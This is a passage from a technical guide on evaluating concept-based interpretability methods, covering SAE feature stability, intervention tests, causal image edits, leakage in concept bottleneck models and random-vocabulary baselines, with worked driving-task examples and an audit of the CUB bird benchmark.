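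Until such tests exist, if an unstable feature's subspace reappears across runs, it is safer to describe the group of features than any one of them. A user can then report that the network represents something in that region without relying on the names of individual features. If neither the feature nor its subspace reappears, there is little reason to keep the feature in the vocabulary. This choice matters most when building a concept bottleneck model from SAE features, because each feature then needs a name.

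### A stable feature can have the wrong name

Stability measures whether the same direction returns in each run. It can't show whether a feature's name is right, because the matching doesn't use names. Suppose a feature in a driving model responds to the stripes of zebra crossings, but its strongest examples all include people. An annotator or a language model calls it "pedestrian". The feature will still reappear in every run, because every run learns from the same activations. As with named concepts, runs that agree may all share an error.

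Jedryszek and Crook's results suggest that a feature's name is often a poor guide to what the feature does, even in a fairly stable dictionary. They added features to Pythia-70M's activations while it generated text, and a language model judged whether the text moved towards the concept in the feature's explanation. It did in 13% of attempts with the weight penalty and 6% without it. These figures cover only features that had a valid explanation, and 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised dictionary had none. Wrong names are only one possible reason for the failures, since the researchers added every feature at the same strength, and a feature that detects a concept may not be able to produce it.

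With several runs, we can check a feature's name with little extra work. After matching the features, we can generate an explanation for each run's version separately, using different example texts or images. If one version is labelled "pedestrian" and its match "zebra crossing", the name is in doubt even though the feature is stable. If both are labelled "pedestrian", the examples may still all contain zebra crossings, and we would need images of people away from crossings and of empty crossings to tell which one the feature responds to.

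## Change a concept's value and see what follows

Changing a concept's value inside the model tests whether the predicted label depends on that concept. Testing what the concept means requires changing the input. For example, you would have to edit the input to find out whether a feature named "pedestrian" responds to people or to zebra crossings. Most published tests change the value inside the model instead.

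### The intervention curve

The standard test corrects a model's concepts step by step and records how often the label is right:

1. Predict the concepts for each test input.
2. Replace one predicted value with its gold value and run the inference layer again.
3. Do the same with two concepts, then three, until every value is gold.
4. Plot label accuracy against the number of concepts corrected.

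If the extractor makes mistakes and the inference layer uses the concepts as intended, label performance should rise as more concepts are corrected. PyC Team's *Quantitative metrics in concept interpretability*, a tutorial for a software library, reports a single score, the average label performance over the chosen sets of corrected concepts. In its worked example, a model decides whether a car may cross a junction. The AUROC for the label was 0.947 with no correction, 0.947 or 0.945 with one concept corrected, and 0.943 with both corrected. None of the corrections raised the AUROC, but the tutorial takes the average of 0.9455 as a sign that interventions work. The average is high only because the model was already good, so it is better to report the change from the uncorrected model.

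The last point on the curve measures only the inference layer, because every concept there has its gold value. With a correct fixed rule, accuracy at that point would be 100% even if the extractor's outputs were random.

### Four extractors in the driving task

Suppose the four kinds of image in the driving task are equally common and the rule is fixed. The table shows action accuracy for the three extractors from the earlier example and for a fourth, which reports both a red light and a pedestrian whenever either is present.

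| Extractor | Concept accuracy | No correction | Correct "red light" only | Correct "pedestrian" only | Correct both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Merged | 62.5% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Reports both | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When only a pedestrian is present, the swapped extractor outputs only "red light". Correcting "red light" to absent removes the only reason to stop, so the car drives on. Correcting "pedestrian" to present as well makes the car stop again, so the curve dips and then recovers. If the rule is right, correcting one concept can turn a right action into a wrong one only when another concept is wrong on the same image, so a dip is good evidence of a wrong concept.

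The dip in accuracy can be small, though. Suppose that out of 100 images, 80 contain neither object, 15 only a red light, 3 only a pedestrian and 2 both. Correcting "red light" in the swapped model then lowers accuracy only to 97%, but all three errors are on images with only a pedestrian. It makes sense to count the labels that change from right to wrong and look at those images, rather than rely on the curve.

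The extractor that reports both objects never produces a dip. Whichever concept we correct, the other still makes the car stop, so this extractor's curve matches that of the correct extractor.

We can detect this extractor without gold values by replacing each prediction with its opposite. Of the three kinds of image on which the car must stop, flipping "red light" changes the action on one for the correct extractor, on all three for the merged one, and on none for the one that reports both. It also changes the action on one for the swapped extractor, so flipping values can't distinguish that extractor from the correct one. A result of zero is also normal if red lights and pedestrians always appear together. In that case, it helps to count the different combinations the extractor outputs. The extractor that reports both uses two of the four, which gives a concept collapse of 0.5. *A Neuro-Symbolic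 Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) provides code for this measure on its own tasks.

### Who supplies the new value

Without gold concepts, the most natural source of corrected values is a person who looks at the image. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts and lay people made two or three corrections on average. These usually made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve label accuracy. The study attributes this to a mismatch between the concepts people adjust and those the model is sensitive to. Flipping the same concepts automatically would help check this explanation. If the label rarely changes, people are choosing concepts that the inference layer hardly uses.

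A vision-language model can correct far more images than a person can, but its mistakes may concentrate on a few concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with a simulated expert on synthetic data. Each was right about 80% of the time, but the language model recovered only 11% of the possible gain, while the expert recovered 42%. The language model did worse because its errors fell mainly on the concept that most often needed correcting. If a vision-language model also named the concepts, using a different one for the corrections is safer, since the same model may repeat its mistakes.

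Whoever supplies the concept values in an intervention test should not know the true class. *Chat-CBM* (2025) tests interventions on datasets without concept labels by having an assistant language model choose which concepts to emphasise, remove or add. The assistant sees the true class, so any rise in accuracy may come from the class label rather than from a better description of the image.

The same problem can be harder to see. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a model that classifies an image by comparing its concept values with those of each class name. They increased the values of concepts that their labels marked as present, which raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, from 81.7% to 87.1%. With shuffled concept labels, accuracy was 81.1%, so the gain depended on raising the right concepts. But the labels came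 from an object detector, which searched each training image only for concepts associated with the image's true class. If the test images were labelled in the same way, the intervention raised only concepts associated with the correct class, which gave the model information about the answer. The shuffled control would not detect this, because shuffling the labels removes that information too.

### Correct and incorrect interventions

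A model that relies on its concepts should improve when we correct them and get worse when we corrupt them. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, tested both on images of birds, animals and faces. They compared an ordinary concept bottleneck model with a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of one number. They also trained a bottleneck model with an extra penalty that groups similar internal filters. Their "concept integrity score" is high if each group of filters responds mainly to one concept and each concept's filters are mostly in one group.

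On the bird data, the concept embedding model gained less from correct values than the ordinary model did. The penalised model gained nearly as much as the ordinary one, and it lost more than the embedding model when all values were wrong. The pattern was similar on the other two datasets. Huang and colleagues conclude that models with higher integrity are more responsive. The penalised and ordinary models don't support this, because the penalised model had the higher integrity score on all three datasets but did not gain more from corrections. Each curve also comes from a single training run.

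The more reliable part of the result is that a richer concept representation can make a model less responsive to corrections, probably because the predicted label depends on more than the value a user changes. As with any change made inside the model, a response to a correction is evidence only that the model uses the concept.

The size of the gain can also mislead when the training annotations are poor. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly corrupted the bird dataset's annotations, trained models on them and then corrected the models' concepts at test time.

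| Noise in training | Label accuracy, no correction | Label accuracy, all concepts corrected | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 25 |
| 20% | 50.4% | 95.7% | 45 |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 49 |

The gain alone is a misleading way to compare the models. The model trained with 40% noise gains the most because it has the most errors to correct, but even with every concept corrected, it is less accurate than the clean model with none corrected. Once every concept is corrected, the extractor no longer affects the prediction, so the remaining errors come from the inference layer. For one sparrow species, Park and colleagues found that 40% noise had greatly reduced the weights of the most informative concepts and given large weights to irrelevant ones.

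They also deliberately entered wrong values to imitate an expert's mistakes. A few wrong values did little harm to the performance of the model trained on clean annotations, but much more to that of models trained on noisy annotations. This matters for natural data, where both the training annotations and the later corrections are likely to contain errors.

### Change the image and watch the concepts

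If we add a red light to a photograph, we know what changed even if nobody has labelled the original. We can then compare the extractor's outputs before and after the edit. The next table gives the average change for the four driving extractors, using equal numbers of images with and without the other object.

| Extractor | Add a red light: change in "red light" | Add a red light: change in "pedestrian" | Add a pedestrian: change in "red light" | Add a pedestrian: change in "pedestrian" |
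|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Merged | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reports both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The merged extractor's "red light" value rises by only 0.5 on average because it is already 1 when a pedestrian is present. All four rows differ, so perfect edits would distinguish the correct extractor from both the swapped one and the one that reports both. The flips and correction curves could not always do this.

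Each entry is a causal effect. Yeh and colleagues describe a measure called the causal concept effect, which has the form

E[f(x) | do(c = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(c = 0)]

where "do" means that we put the concept into the input or take it out, instead of comparing inputs that already differ. In its original use, f is a model's label output, so the effect measures use. Putting a concept output in place of f gives the entries above, which concern meaning.

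Comparing unedited images can suggest an effect that editing the concept would not show. Yeh and colleagues imagine a classifier that responds only to an animal's color, in a dataset where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. If the output is 1 for white and 0 for black, it averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on dogs, which suggests a strong response to cats. But turning a white cat into a white dog would not change the output, so the causal effect of "cat" is zero. Similarly, if pedestrians in street scenes mostly appear at crossings, an extractor meant to detect pedestrians can detect crossings instead and still do well on ordinary photographs.

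Huang and colleagues masked the parts of a bird that were relevant to several concepts, and the scores for some of those concepts rose when they should have fallen. Two of the four concept predictions they display became wrong, but the model still named the right species, so checking only the species prediction would not have exposed the problem.

They also removed the background from all test images and measured the relative loss of accuracy. On the bird data, concept accuracy fell by 5% to 6% and label accuracy by 42% to 49%, depending on the model. The models may have relied on the background, but part of the loss may also have occurred because images without a background look unlike anything in training. With so many concepts per bird, a few extra concept errors in each image may also be enough to change the predicted species.

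Generative models can make more natural edits. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image generator with a built-in concept layer. A user switches a concept on or off, and a mask confines the edit to the most relevant regions. The evaluation measures whether the edits change the prediction and how close the images stay to the originals. Neither measure shows that the intended object changed. If the generator's "pedestrian" concept is wrong, its edits will be wrong too, so a person should check a sample of them.

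Editing can also leave traces. Erasing a pedestrian may leave a shadow, and adding a red light may leave a visible outline that the extractor responds to. Two suitable controls are adding and removing an irrelevant object of the same size, such as a mailbox, and repeating the test with a different editing tool. For the feature that might respond to zebra crossings, the useful edits are to remove people from crossings, remove crossings from beneath people, and add people to ordinary pavements.

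### Masking and completeness

Masking tests identify which concepts a model needs. Yeh and colleagues describe two versions. Masking the most important concepts should greatly reduce performance if those concepts are necessary, and keeping only those concepts should preserve performance if they are sufficient.

In the driving task, we can mask a concept by fixing its value at 0. For the correct and swapped extractors, masking either concept reduces accuracy from 100% to 75%. For the extractor that reports both, masking either one has no effect, so each concept is sufficient alone and neither is necessary. Masking therefore reveals the redundancy but not the swapped names. Low importance is also not a reason to delete several concepts at once, since masking both would make the car drive on every time.

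The completeness score measures how much of the model's performance above chance a predictor can recover from the concepts. It depends on the whole set. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, m inputs are independent coin flips and the label is their XOR. All m concepts together have a completeness of 1, but if we leave out any one, the others predict no better than guessing and completeness falls to 0. ConceptSHAP divides the score among the concepts by averaging each one's contribution over all possible subsets, which gives each concept 1/m in this example.

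Completeness also depends on how chance is defined. If the correct extractor's "red light" is the only concept available, the best predictor gets 75% of actions right. Against a chance level of 50%, completeness is 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5. But a car that always stops is also right 75% of the time, and against that baseline completeness is 0. The PyC tutorial divides the concept model's AUROC of 0.947 by the 0.976 of a model without a bottleneck, which gives 97%, and does not subtract chance. Subtracting the chance value of 0.5 from both gives 94%.

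A high score means the concepts contain enough information to predict the label. It does not show that the original model uses that information in the same way, because a newly trained predictor can be used to compute the score.

### When the measure of faithfulness fails

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation the model performs. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) criticizes the usual ways of measuring this for concepts discovered without labels. One common method deletes concepts in order of importance and treats a larger drop in performance as a sign of greater faithfulness. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others. Setting a concept's value to zero may also produce activations the network never encounters on real inputs, and its behavior there is weak evidence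 about whether the explanation is faithful.

They then tested three measures that rebuild the model's output from the explanation instead. For an image classifier, they constructed a perfect explanation from the weights of its final layer. Next they randomised the importance of each concept, and finally the concepts as well. A sound measure should score the explanation lower at each step.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
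|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness with a trained network (higher is better) | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| Reconstruction of activations (higher is better) | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF, Kumar and Ahuja's measure (lower is better) | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The first two rows show how often the rebuilt output gives the same top class as the model. In the first row, random concepts score far better than perfect ones. This is partly an estimation error, because the completeness score assumes the best possible predictor, and the one trained on the perfect explanation was clearly far from that. A second version of the predictor, trained with a different loss, scored about 6% in all three cases. Reconstruction doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect when they are random.

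SURF multiplies each concept value by its stated importance, adds up the results to rebuild the class probabilities, and compares these with the model's probabilities over all classes. An error of 0.2 means a fifth of the probability is on the wrong classes. The perfect explanation has the same linear form as SURF, so SURF was bound to give it a perfect score. SURF's response to random importances is better evidence in its favor.

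Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven methods for discovering concepts in this classifier, with five concepts per class. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had the lowest error, at 0.195. Their explanations gave the same top class as the model 99.2% of the time, but the rank correlation over all classes was only 0.37, so they reproduced the winning class much better than the order of the others. SURF applies only to a network's final layer, while researchers often train SAEs on earlier ones. It also doesn't check concept names, so the error would stay the same if we swapped "red light" and "pedestrian".

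### Ablating and steering SAE features

SAE features usually feed into the rest of the original network, so we intervene on the network's activations. If feature j has the value hⱼ and the decoder vector dⱼ, the two basic changes to an activation a are

- ablation: a′ = a − hⱼdⱼ, which removes the feature's contribution
- steering: a′ = a + s·dⱼ, which adds the feature with strength s

We then run the remaining layers and compare the outputs. We subtract the contribution from a instead of replacing a with the SAE's reconstruction, which keeps the reconstruction error out of the comparison.

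Ablation tests whether the network's output depends on the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues used a form of ablation and found that GPT-2 depends more on stable features than on unstable ones. Ablation has the same two problems here as with named concepts. If several features represent the same thing, removing one may have no visible effect, so related features should be removed together as well as individually. And if two decoder vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.6, removing a feature with a value of 2 also reduces the activation in the other feature's direction by 1.2, so the change in output may be due to the other feature.

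Steering tests what the network does when we add the feature. If a language model starts to write about traffic lights, the feature affects the output in a way that fits the name "traffic light", but this doesn't show which inputs activate the feature. Failed steering doesn't show that the name is wrong, since a feature may detect traffic lights well without making the model mention them.

The TCAV score is a form of weak steering that requires no choice of strength. Yeh and colleagues define it as the share of a class's training examples for which a tiny step in the concept's direction raises the class score. Some random directions will also raise the class score, so the concept's TCAV score is compared with those of directions learned from random examples. Because the step is tiny, the TCAV score doesn't measure what happens when the concept is fully present. If the concept's direction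 is close to that of a correlated concept, the score may reflect either one.

A targeted-change test is stricter because it also checks that unrelated answers stay the same. Suppose editing the "red light" features of a driving model changes its answer about the light in 80% of cases and leaves its answer about pedestrians unchanged in 60%, for an average score of 0.70. An edit that always changes both answers would score 1 on the first part and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.50. RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark, applies this idea to facts in language models, for example by trying to change which country a city is in without changing the language spoken there. SAEBench, from 2025, includes a related test, in which removing the features for one category should impair the classifier for that category but not the classifiers for other categories.

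A method that gives good results still has to beat simpler ones. AxBench, another benchmark from 2025, compared ways of detecting and steering concepts in language models, and SAEs were not competitive at either. Ordinary prompting steered best. This result is about control, so SAE features may still describe a network well, but it weakens the case for treating successful steering of selected features as evidence for the whole dictionary.

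### Which concepts, in what order, by how much

It makes sense to start with concepts that the labels do not determine or on which separately trained models disagree. Each should be changed alone before several are changed together, because an average over many concepts can hide a large drop for one of them. Mutually exclusive concepts, such as alternative wing colors, should instead be changed together, because setting "black wings" to present while "white wings" is also present describes a bird that never occurred in training.

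The best order for correcting concepts depends on the purpose. Park and colleagues compared a random order with correcting the most uncertain concepts first and with correcting those that most affect the label first. Starting with the most uncertain concepts is useful for helping a user fix errors. With 40% noise, about a quarter of the bird concepts accounted for nearly all the damage. The model was right about these only 40% of the time, compared with 99% for the rest, and it tended to be uncertain about them. But a reasoning shortcut can make the model confidently wrong about a concept, and this order would leave that concept until last. Several random orders, with the results kept separate, are better for looking for wrong meanings. In the merged driving extractor, for example, accuracy falls if we correct "red light" first but not if we correct "pedestrian" first.

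The right size of change depends on what the concept values represent. If they are probabilities, 0 and 1 are natural choices. If they are raw scores that the model would convert into probabilities, setting "red light" to 1 corresponds to a probability of only 73%. A safer choice is a high or low percentile of the values the concept took in training.

Shi and colleagues set their unit of change to the 90th percentile of positive concept values and found that half a unit worked best. On ImageNet, this corrected 41% of the model's errors and changed 2.7% of its correct labels. On the bird data, the figures were 61% and 9.9%. Stronger changes did substantially more damage. Trying several strengths shows whether the effect grows steadily or appears only at extreme values, where the network may be responding to an unfamiliar activation instead of the concept.

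If we change one concept and leave related ones alone, the resulting combination may be unfamiliar or even impossible. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) proposes using an expert's correction to fill in related concepts, based on how often they occur together. This keeps the combination plausible and saves the expert work, but in a diagnostic test we would no longer know which change affected the label. For diagnosis, we can instead discard altered combinations that are far from every combination the extractor produced in training.

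One easy control is to round the model's predictions without correcting them, so that 0.9 becomes 1 and 0.1 becomes 0. This leaves every yes-or-no answer unchanged. If label accuracy falls anyway, the inference layer may have been using information leaked through the exact values, and any real correction would remove that information too.

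## Check for hidden information and compare with random vocabularies

Here is an invented example of leakage through a concept's exact value. Suppose a car may turn right at a red light if nobody is crossing, and its concept vocabulary includes "red light" but not "pedestrian". Of 100 images with a red light, 50 also show a pedestrian crossing. The extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.91 when nobody is crossing and 0.97 when someone is, and the inference layer outputs "turn right" whenever the value is below 0.94.

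| What the inference layer receives | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values, 0.91 or 0.97 | 100% | 100% |
| Rounded values, always 1 | 100% | 50% |

The hidden code doubles label accuracy, but the concept detects red lights no better than before. Someone who reads 0.97 would take it to mean slightly more confidence that the light is red, and can't tell that the car is waiting for a pedestrian. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes how leakage lets a label classifier perform "absurdly well even when it shouldn't".

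### Tests that need only task labels

A label probe is a simple classifier that we train to predict the label from the concept values alone. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, use such probes to measure two gaps:

- The encoding gap is the probe's accuracy on exact values minus its accuracy on rounded ones. In the turning example it is 50 points.
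- The bypass gap is the model's own label accuracy minus the probe's accuracy on exact values. A large gap suggests that label information reaches the output without passing through the displayed concepts.

Measuring the encoding gap for one concept at a time can show which concept leaks.

An encoding gap can come from leakage or from real uncertainty about the concept, which also helps to predict labels. A simple calculation can often distinguish the two. Suppose the value is a well-calibrated probability and the label depends on the image only through this concept. An increase from 0.91 to 0.97 then makes a red light 6 percentage points more likely, so the probability of any label can change by at most 6 points. In the example, the probability of "turn right" falls from 1 to 0, which would require either leakage or very poor calibration. With several concepts, we would compare images whose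 other concept values are similar.

Correlations between concepts are another sign of hidden information, if we know what they should be. In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) trained two bottleneck models on three independent concepts. One passed probabilities to the inference layer and the other passed raw scores. Their accuracies were almost identical, but the correlations between different concepts were at most 0.04 with probabilities and up to 0.38 with raw scores. On natural data we seldom know the true correlations, and measuring them requires gold concept labels.

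### Scores that need gold concepts

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) defines impure concepts as ones that encode correlations absent from the gold concepts. The oracle impurity score of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measures this. For each pair of concepts, we train a classifier to predict gold concept j from the learned value of concept i, and record its AUROC as Pᵢⱼ. We then do the same with the gold value of concept i, which gives Gᵢⱼ. With k concepts,

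oracle impurity = (2/k) × √(Σ (Pᵢⱼ − Gᵢⱼ)²), summed over all i and j

The score subtracts G, so it doesn't penalise real correlations. Here are its values for two independent concepts. The leaking extractor's "red light" value also reveals whether there is a pedestrian. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Extractor | "Red light" predicts red lights | "Red light" predicts pedestrians | "Pedestrian" predicts red lights | "Pedestrian" predicts pedestrians | Oracle impurity |
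|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaking | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Swapped | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The swapped extractor has the worst score although it has no hidden code, so a high score may come from wrong grounding rather than leakage. The individual AUROCs show which of the two is the cause.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the score on artificial values for five mildly correlated concepts. In the pure version, each value was random, between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 slots, one for every combination of the other four concepts, and drew the value from the matching slot. Each value then encoded all five concepts, using differences of about 0.003. Both versions were perfectly accurate after rounding, but oracle impurity was 4.7% for the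 pure version and 22.6% for the impure one. Four older measures of how well a representation separates its factors hardly differed between the two versions.

Given how weakly the concepts were correlated, a perfect classifier would have scored the impure version at about 75%. The trained classifiers detected only part of the hidden information, so a low score from this kind of probe doesn't rule out leakage.

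Information may also be spread over several concepts. The niche impurity score removes every learned concept whose correlation with a given gold concept exceeds a threshold, then tests how well the rest predict that gold concept. The score is the AUROC averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. The pure values scored 66% and the impure ones 72%, so the score is hard to interpret without a clean baseline.

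Other scores measure the excess in bits. In the turning example, someone who knows that the light is red still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the action. Knowing the exact value removes that uncertainty, so 1 bit has leaked. According to Saralajew and colleagues, Parisini and colleagues (2025) developed an information-based account that treats leakage about the label separately from leakage between concepts. These scores, too, require gold concepts to separate the excess from what the concept itself reveals.

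### How much ordinary bottlenecks hide

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) mainly argues that ordinary training requires each unit to predict its concept but never penalises it for containing other information. In the extreme case, the "red light" unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept loss.

To measure what the units contain, the researchers withheld some attributes from training. They trained one classifier to predict a withheld attribute from the gold concepts, and another to predict it from the gold concepts and the model's internal values. The hidden information is the reduction in uncertainty from adding the internal values, as a share of the attribute's entropy. This test needs gold labels for the withheld attributes as well as for the concepts.

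They also built a "minimal" bottleneck with an extra penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the unit's value towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, which discourages any other variation. The table shows results for the strongest penalty they tried.

| Dataset | Hidden information, ordinary | Hidden information, minimal | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, minimal |
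|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the two datasets of simple objects, removing the hidden information also removed most of the label accuracy. All the models predicted the concepts perfectly on these datasets, so concept accuracy could not reveal the hidden information. The ordinary bottleneck also retained about a fifth of the information about the viewing angle in Shapes3D, which was irrelevant to the label. The penalty removed much less hidden information on photographs, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on varied data.

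A loss of label accuracy isn't always worth accepting. Saralajew and colleagues cite an argument by Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) that an incomplete vocabulary may need some leakage to be accurate and correctable. If we removed the code from the turning example, the car would have to ignore pedestrians or never turn on red. Adding a "pedestrian" concept would solve the problem without leakage.

### Why a right correction can increase the error

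Suppose a user sees the value 0.91 in the turning example, confirms that the light is red and sets the value to 1. The inference layer treats anything above 0.94 as a sign of a pedestrian, so the car waits on a clear road. Correcting all 100 images this way lowers label accuracy from 100% to 50%, even though every correction is right.

Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts could increase the error of ordinary bottlenecks. On AwA2, where little information was hidden, all the models responded similarly to corrections. The researchers also criticise the usual practice of setting a raw score to a high percentile of the unit's values, because it ignores how those values are distributed when the concept is present.

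Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues observed the same problem on images of simple shapes. Random corrections raised accuracy in a model that passed probabilities to the inference layer and lowered it in one that passed raw scores. The raw-score model was also more impure. The two models needed different kinds of correction, which might have caused the opposite results, so the researchers also compared two raw-score models whose inference layers differed in size. Corrections again harmed the more impure model.

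Leakage can also make a model fail on new data. In another experiment, 75% of the training images had a background colour that depended on the label. When tested on images without these colours, the model still predicted the concepts well but often got the label wrong, even though the concepts fully determined the label. The concept values had probably passed information about the background colour to the inference layer.

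### A remedy that rewards label information

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise all the information that passes from the input to the concepts. Their objective is to maximise

I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β·I(X;C)

where I is the information that two variables share, X is the input, Z the network's internal representation, C the concept values and Y the label. β sets the strength of the penalty.

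On the bird data, this raised the label accuracy of an ordinary jointly trained bottleneck from 70.8% to 72.7%. The results on AwA2 were mixed, and both versions of the penalty slightly lowered label accuracy for two kinds of bottleneck. Galliamov and colleagues also report less leakage and more reliable corrections.

However, the formula treats a hidden code the same way as a concept's own information. The code in the turning example adds 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the label, so keeping it improves the objective whenever β is below 1. The minimal bottleneck penalises only information that the gold concept can't explain, which targets leakage more directly but requires concept labels during training. Both methods still need the tests above, because a change in label accuracy doesn't measure leakage.

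### Replace the vocabulary with nonsense

Accuracy can also be high because the vocabulary is large. Some bottlenecks use a vision-language model, which turns an image and a phrase into vectors and uses their similarity as the concept's value. If z is the image vector, with d numbers, and W has one row for each of k phrases, the concept values are s = Wz. If the rows of W are random, we can almost always recover z exactly from s once k is at least d.

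With d = 2, two meaningless concepts could be s₁ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ and s₂ = 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂. If the label depends on z₁, the inference layer can compute 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂, which equals z₁. In general, if z can be recovered linearly from s, a linear inference layer on s can do whatever a linear layer on z could do, regardless of what the phrases mean. The completeness score that Yeh and colleagues describe has the same weakness. Bottleneck models have reached high accuracy with irrelevant vocabularies, such as terms from Roman law or randomly generated words.

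With fewer than d random concepts, some of z is lost. On average, k random directions capture k/d of the squared length of any fixed direction, such as the one that separates two species. For a vector of 512 numbers, this gives:

| Random concepts | Average share captured |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 32 | 6% |
| 112 | 22% |
| 256 | 50% |
| 512 or more | 100% |

These shares show why accuracy tends to rise with vocabulary size even if the words mean nothing. They are not themselves accuracies, since part of a direction may be enough to separate two classes. Published vocabularies for the bird dataset range from 32 to 10,000 concepts, and high accuracy with the largest ones is not evidence that the names are right.

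Every claim about accuracy therefore needs a comparison with a meaningless vocabulary of the same size:

- **Random words** pass through the same text encoder as the real phrases, so they show whether the content of the phrases matters.
- **Random directions** replace the concept vectors themselves. They also work for SAE features, provided that the number of active features per input stays the same.
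- **Shuffled names** are useful only where something depends on the names, such as a fixed rule or a person making corrections. If we retrain the inference layer after shuffling, it learns the same weights in a new order and accuracy doesn't change.

If a named vocabulary reaches 75% accuracy and ten random ones average 73%, the choice of names adds about two points. If the random ones average 40%, the named concepts contain much more information about the labels, but they may still respond to the wrong things. The comparison is worth repeating at several vocabulary sizes, because a difference at 50 concepts may disappear at 500.

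We should also count the effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. A model with 10,000 concepts may use 2,000 of them to recognise one species, which is too many for anyone to read. Limiting each class to five concepts makes the explanation readable and makes it harder for a random vocabulary to fit the classes. But we must also select the random concepts from an equally large pool, because the best five of 10,000 random directions capture over 10% of a fixed direction in 512 dimensions, compared with 1% for five chosen at random.

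Even yes-or-no concepts can serve as arbitrary codes. If we flip 20 coins for each of 200 species and treat the results as that species' "concepts", there is a 98% chance that every species gets a different code. A model that recognises the species could then predict every "concept" perfectly, and the "concepts" would determine the species.

### An audit of the bird benchmark

The usual version of the bird dataset has a similar structure, because the majority vote gives every image of a species the same 112 concept values, so each species has its own code. Correcting every concept supplies this code, which probably explains why doing so made Park and colleagues' clean model almost perfectly accurate.

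Saralajew and colleagues compared these species-level values with the original annotations of each image. The two matched on about 82% of image-concept pairs, and on 84% when the annotator was certain. An extractor that followed the visible evidence should match the species-level values about 82% of the time, but an ordinary bottleneck matched 94.8%. The 82% is only a rough guide, because a single worker annotated each image and workers made mistakes. A separate check also suggests that models learn the species codes. After rounding, a concept embedding model's predictions differed from the nearest species code on only 3.9 of 112 concepts, whereas an image's own annotations differ from its species' code on about 20.

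The researchers then predicted the species from the gold annotations of each image. The best classifier reached 37.5%, far above the 0.5% expected by chance but well below the 70% or more often reported for bottleneck models. Because the annotations are noisy and lack detail, this figure is a reference point rather than an upper limit. The next table compares this figure with results from trained models and label probes. The "local" model scores each concept from small image patches and is trained only on concept labels, so it has no label predictor of its own.

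| Model | Concept labels in training | Own label accuracy | Probe, exact values | Probe, rounded values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | Species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding | Species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Local | Species-level | none | 42.8% | 46.0% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | Per image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding | Per image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
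| Local | Per image | none | 25.2% | 21.8% |

With per-image labels, the concept embedding model has a bypass gap of 15 points. A probe on the vectors that represent its concepts reaches 68.6%, so those vectors hold the information missing from the values a user sees. The ordinary bottleneck has almost no bypass gap, but its rounded values still support 52% accuracy, well above the 37.5% reference. With species-level labels, rounding removes almost nothing, because a yes-or-no code can identify the species by itself.

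To find out how species information enters the concept values, Saralajew and colleagues varied the size of the image region behind each value.

| Region behind each concept value | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

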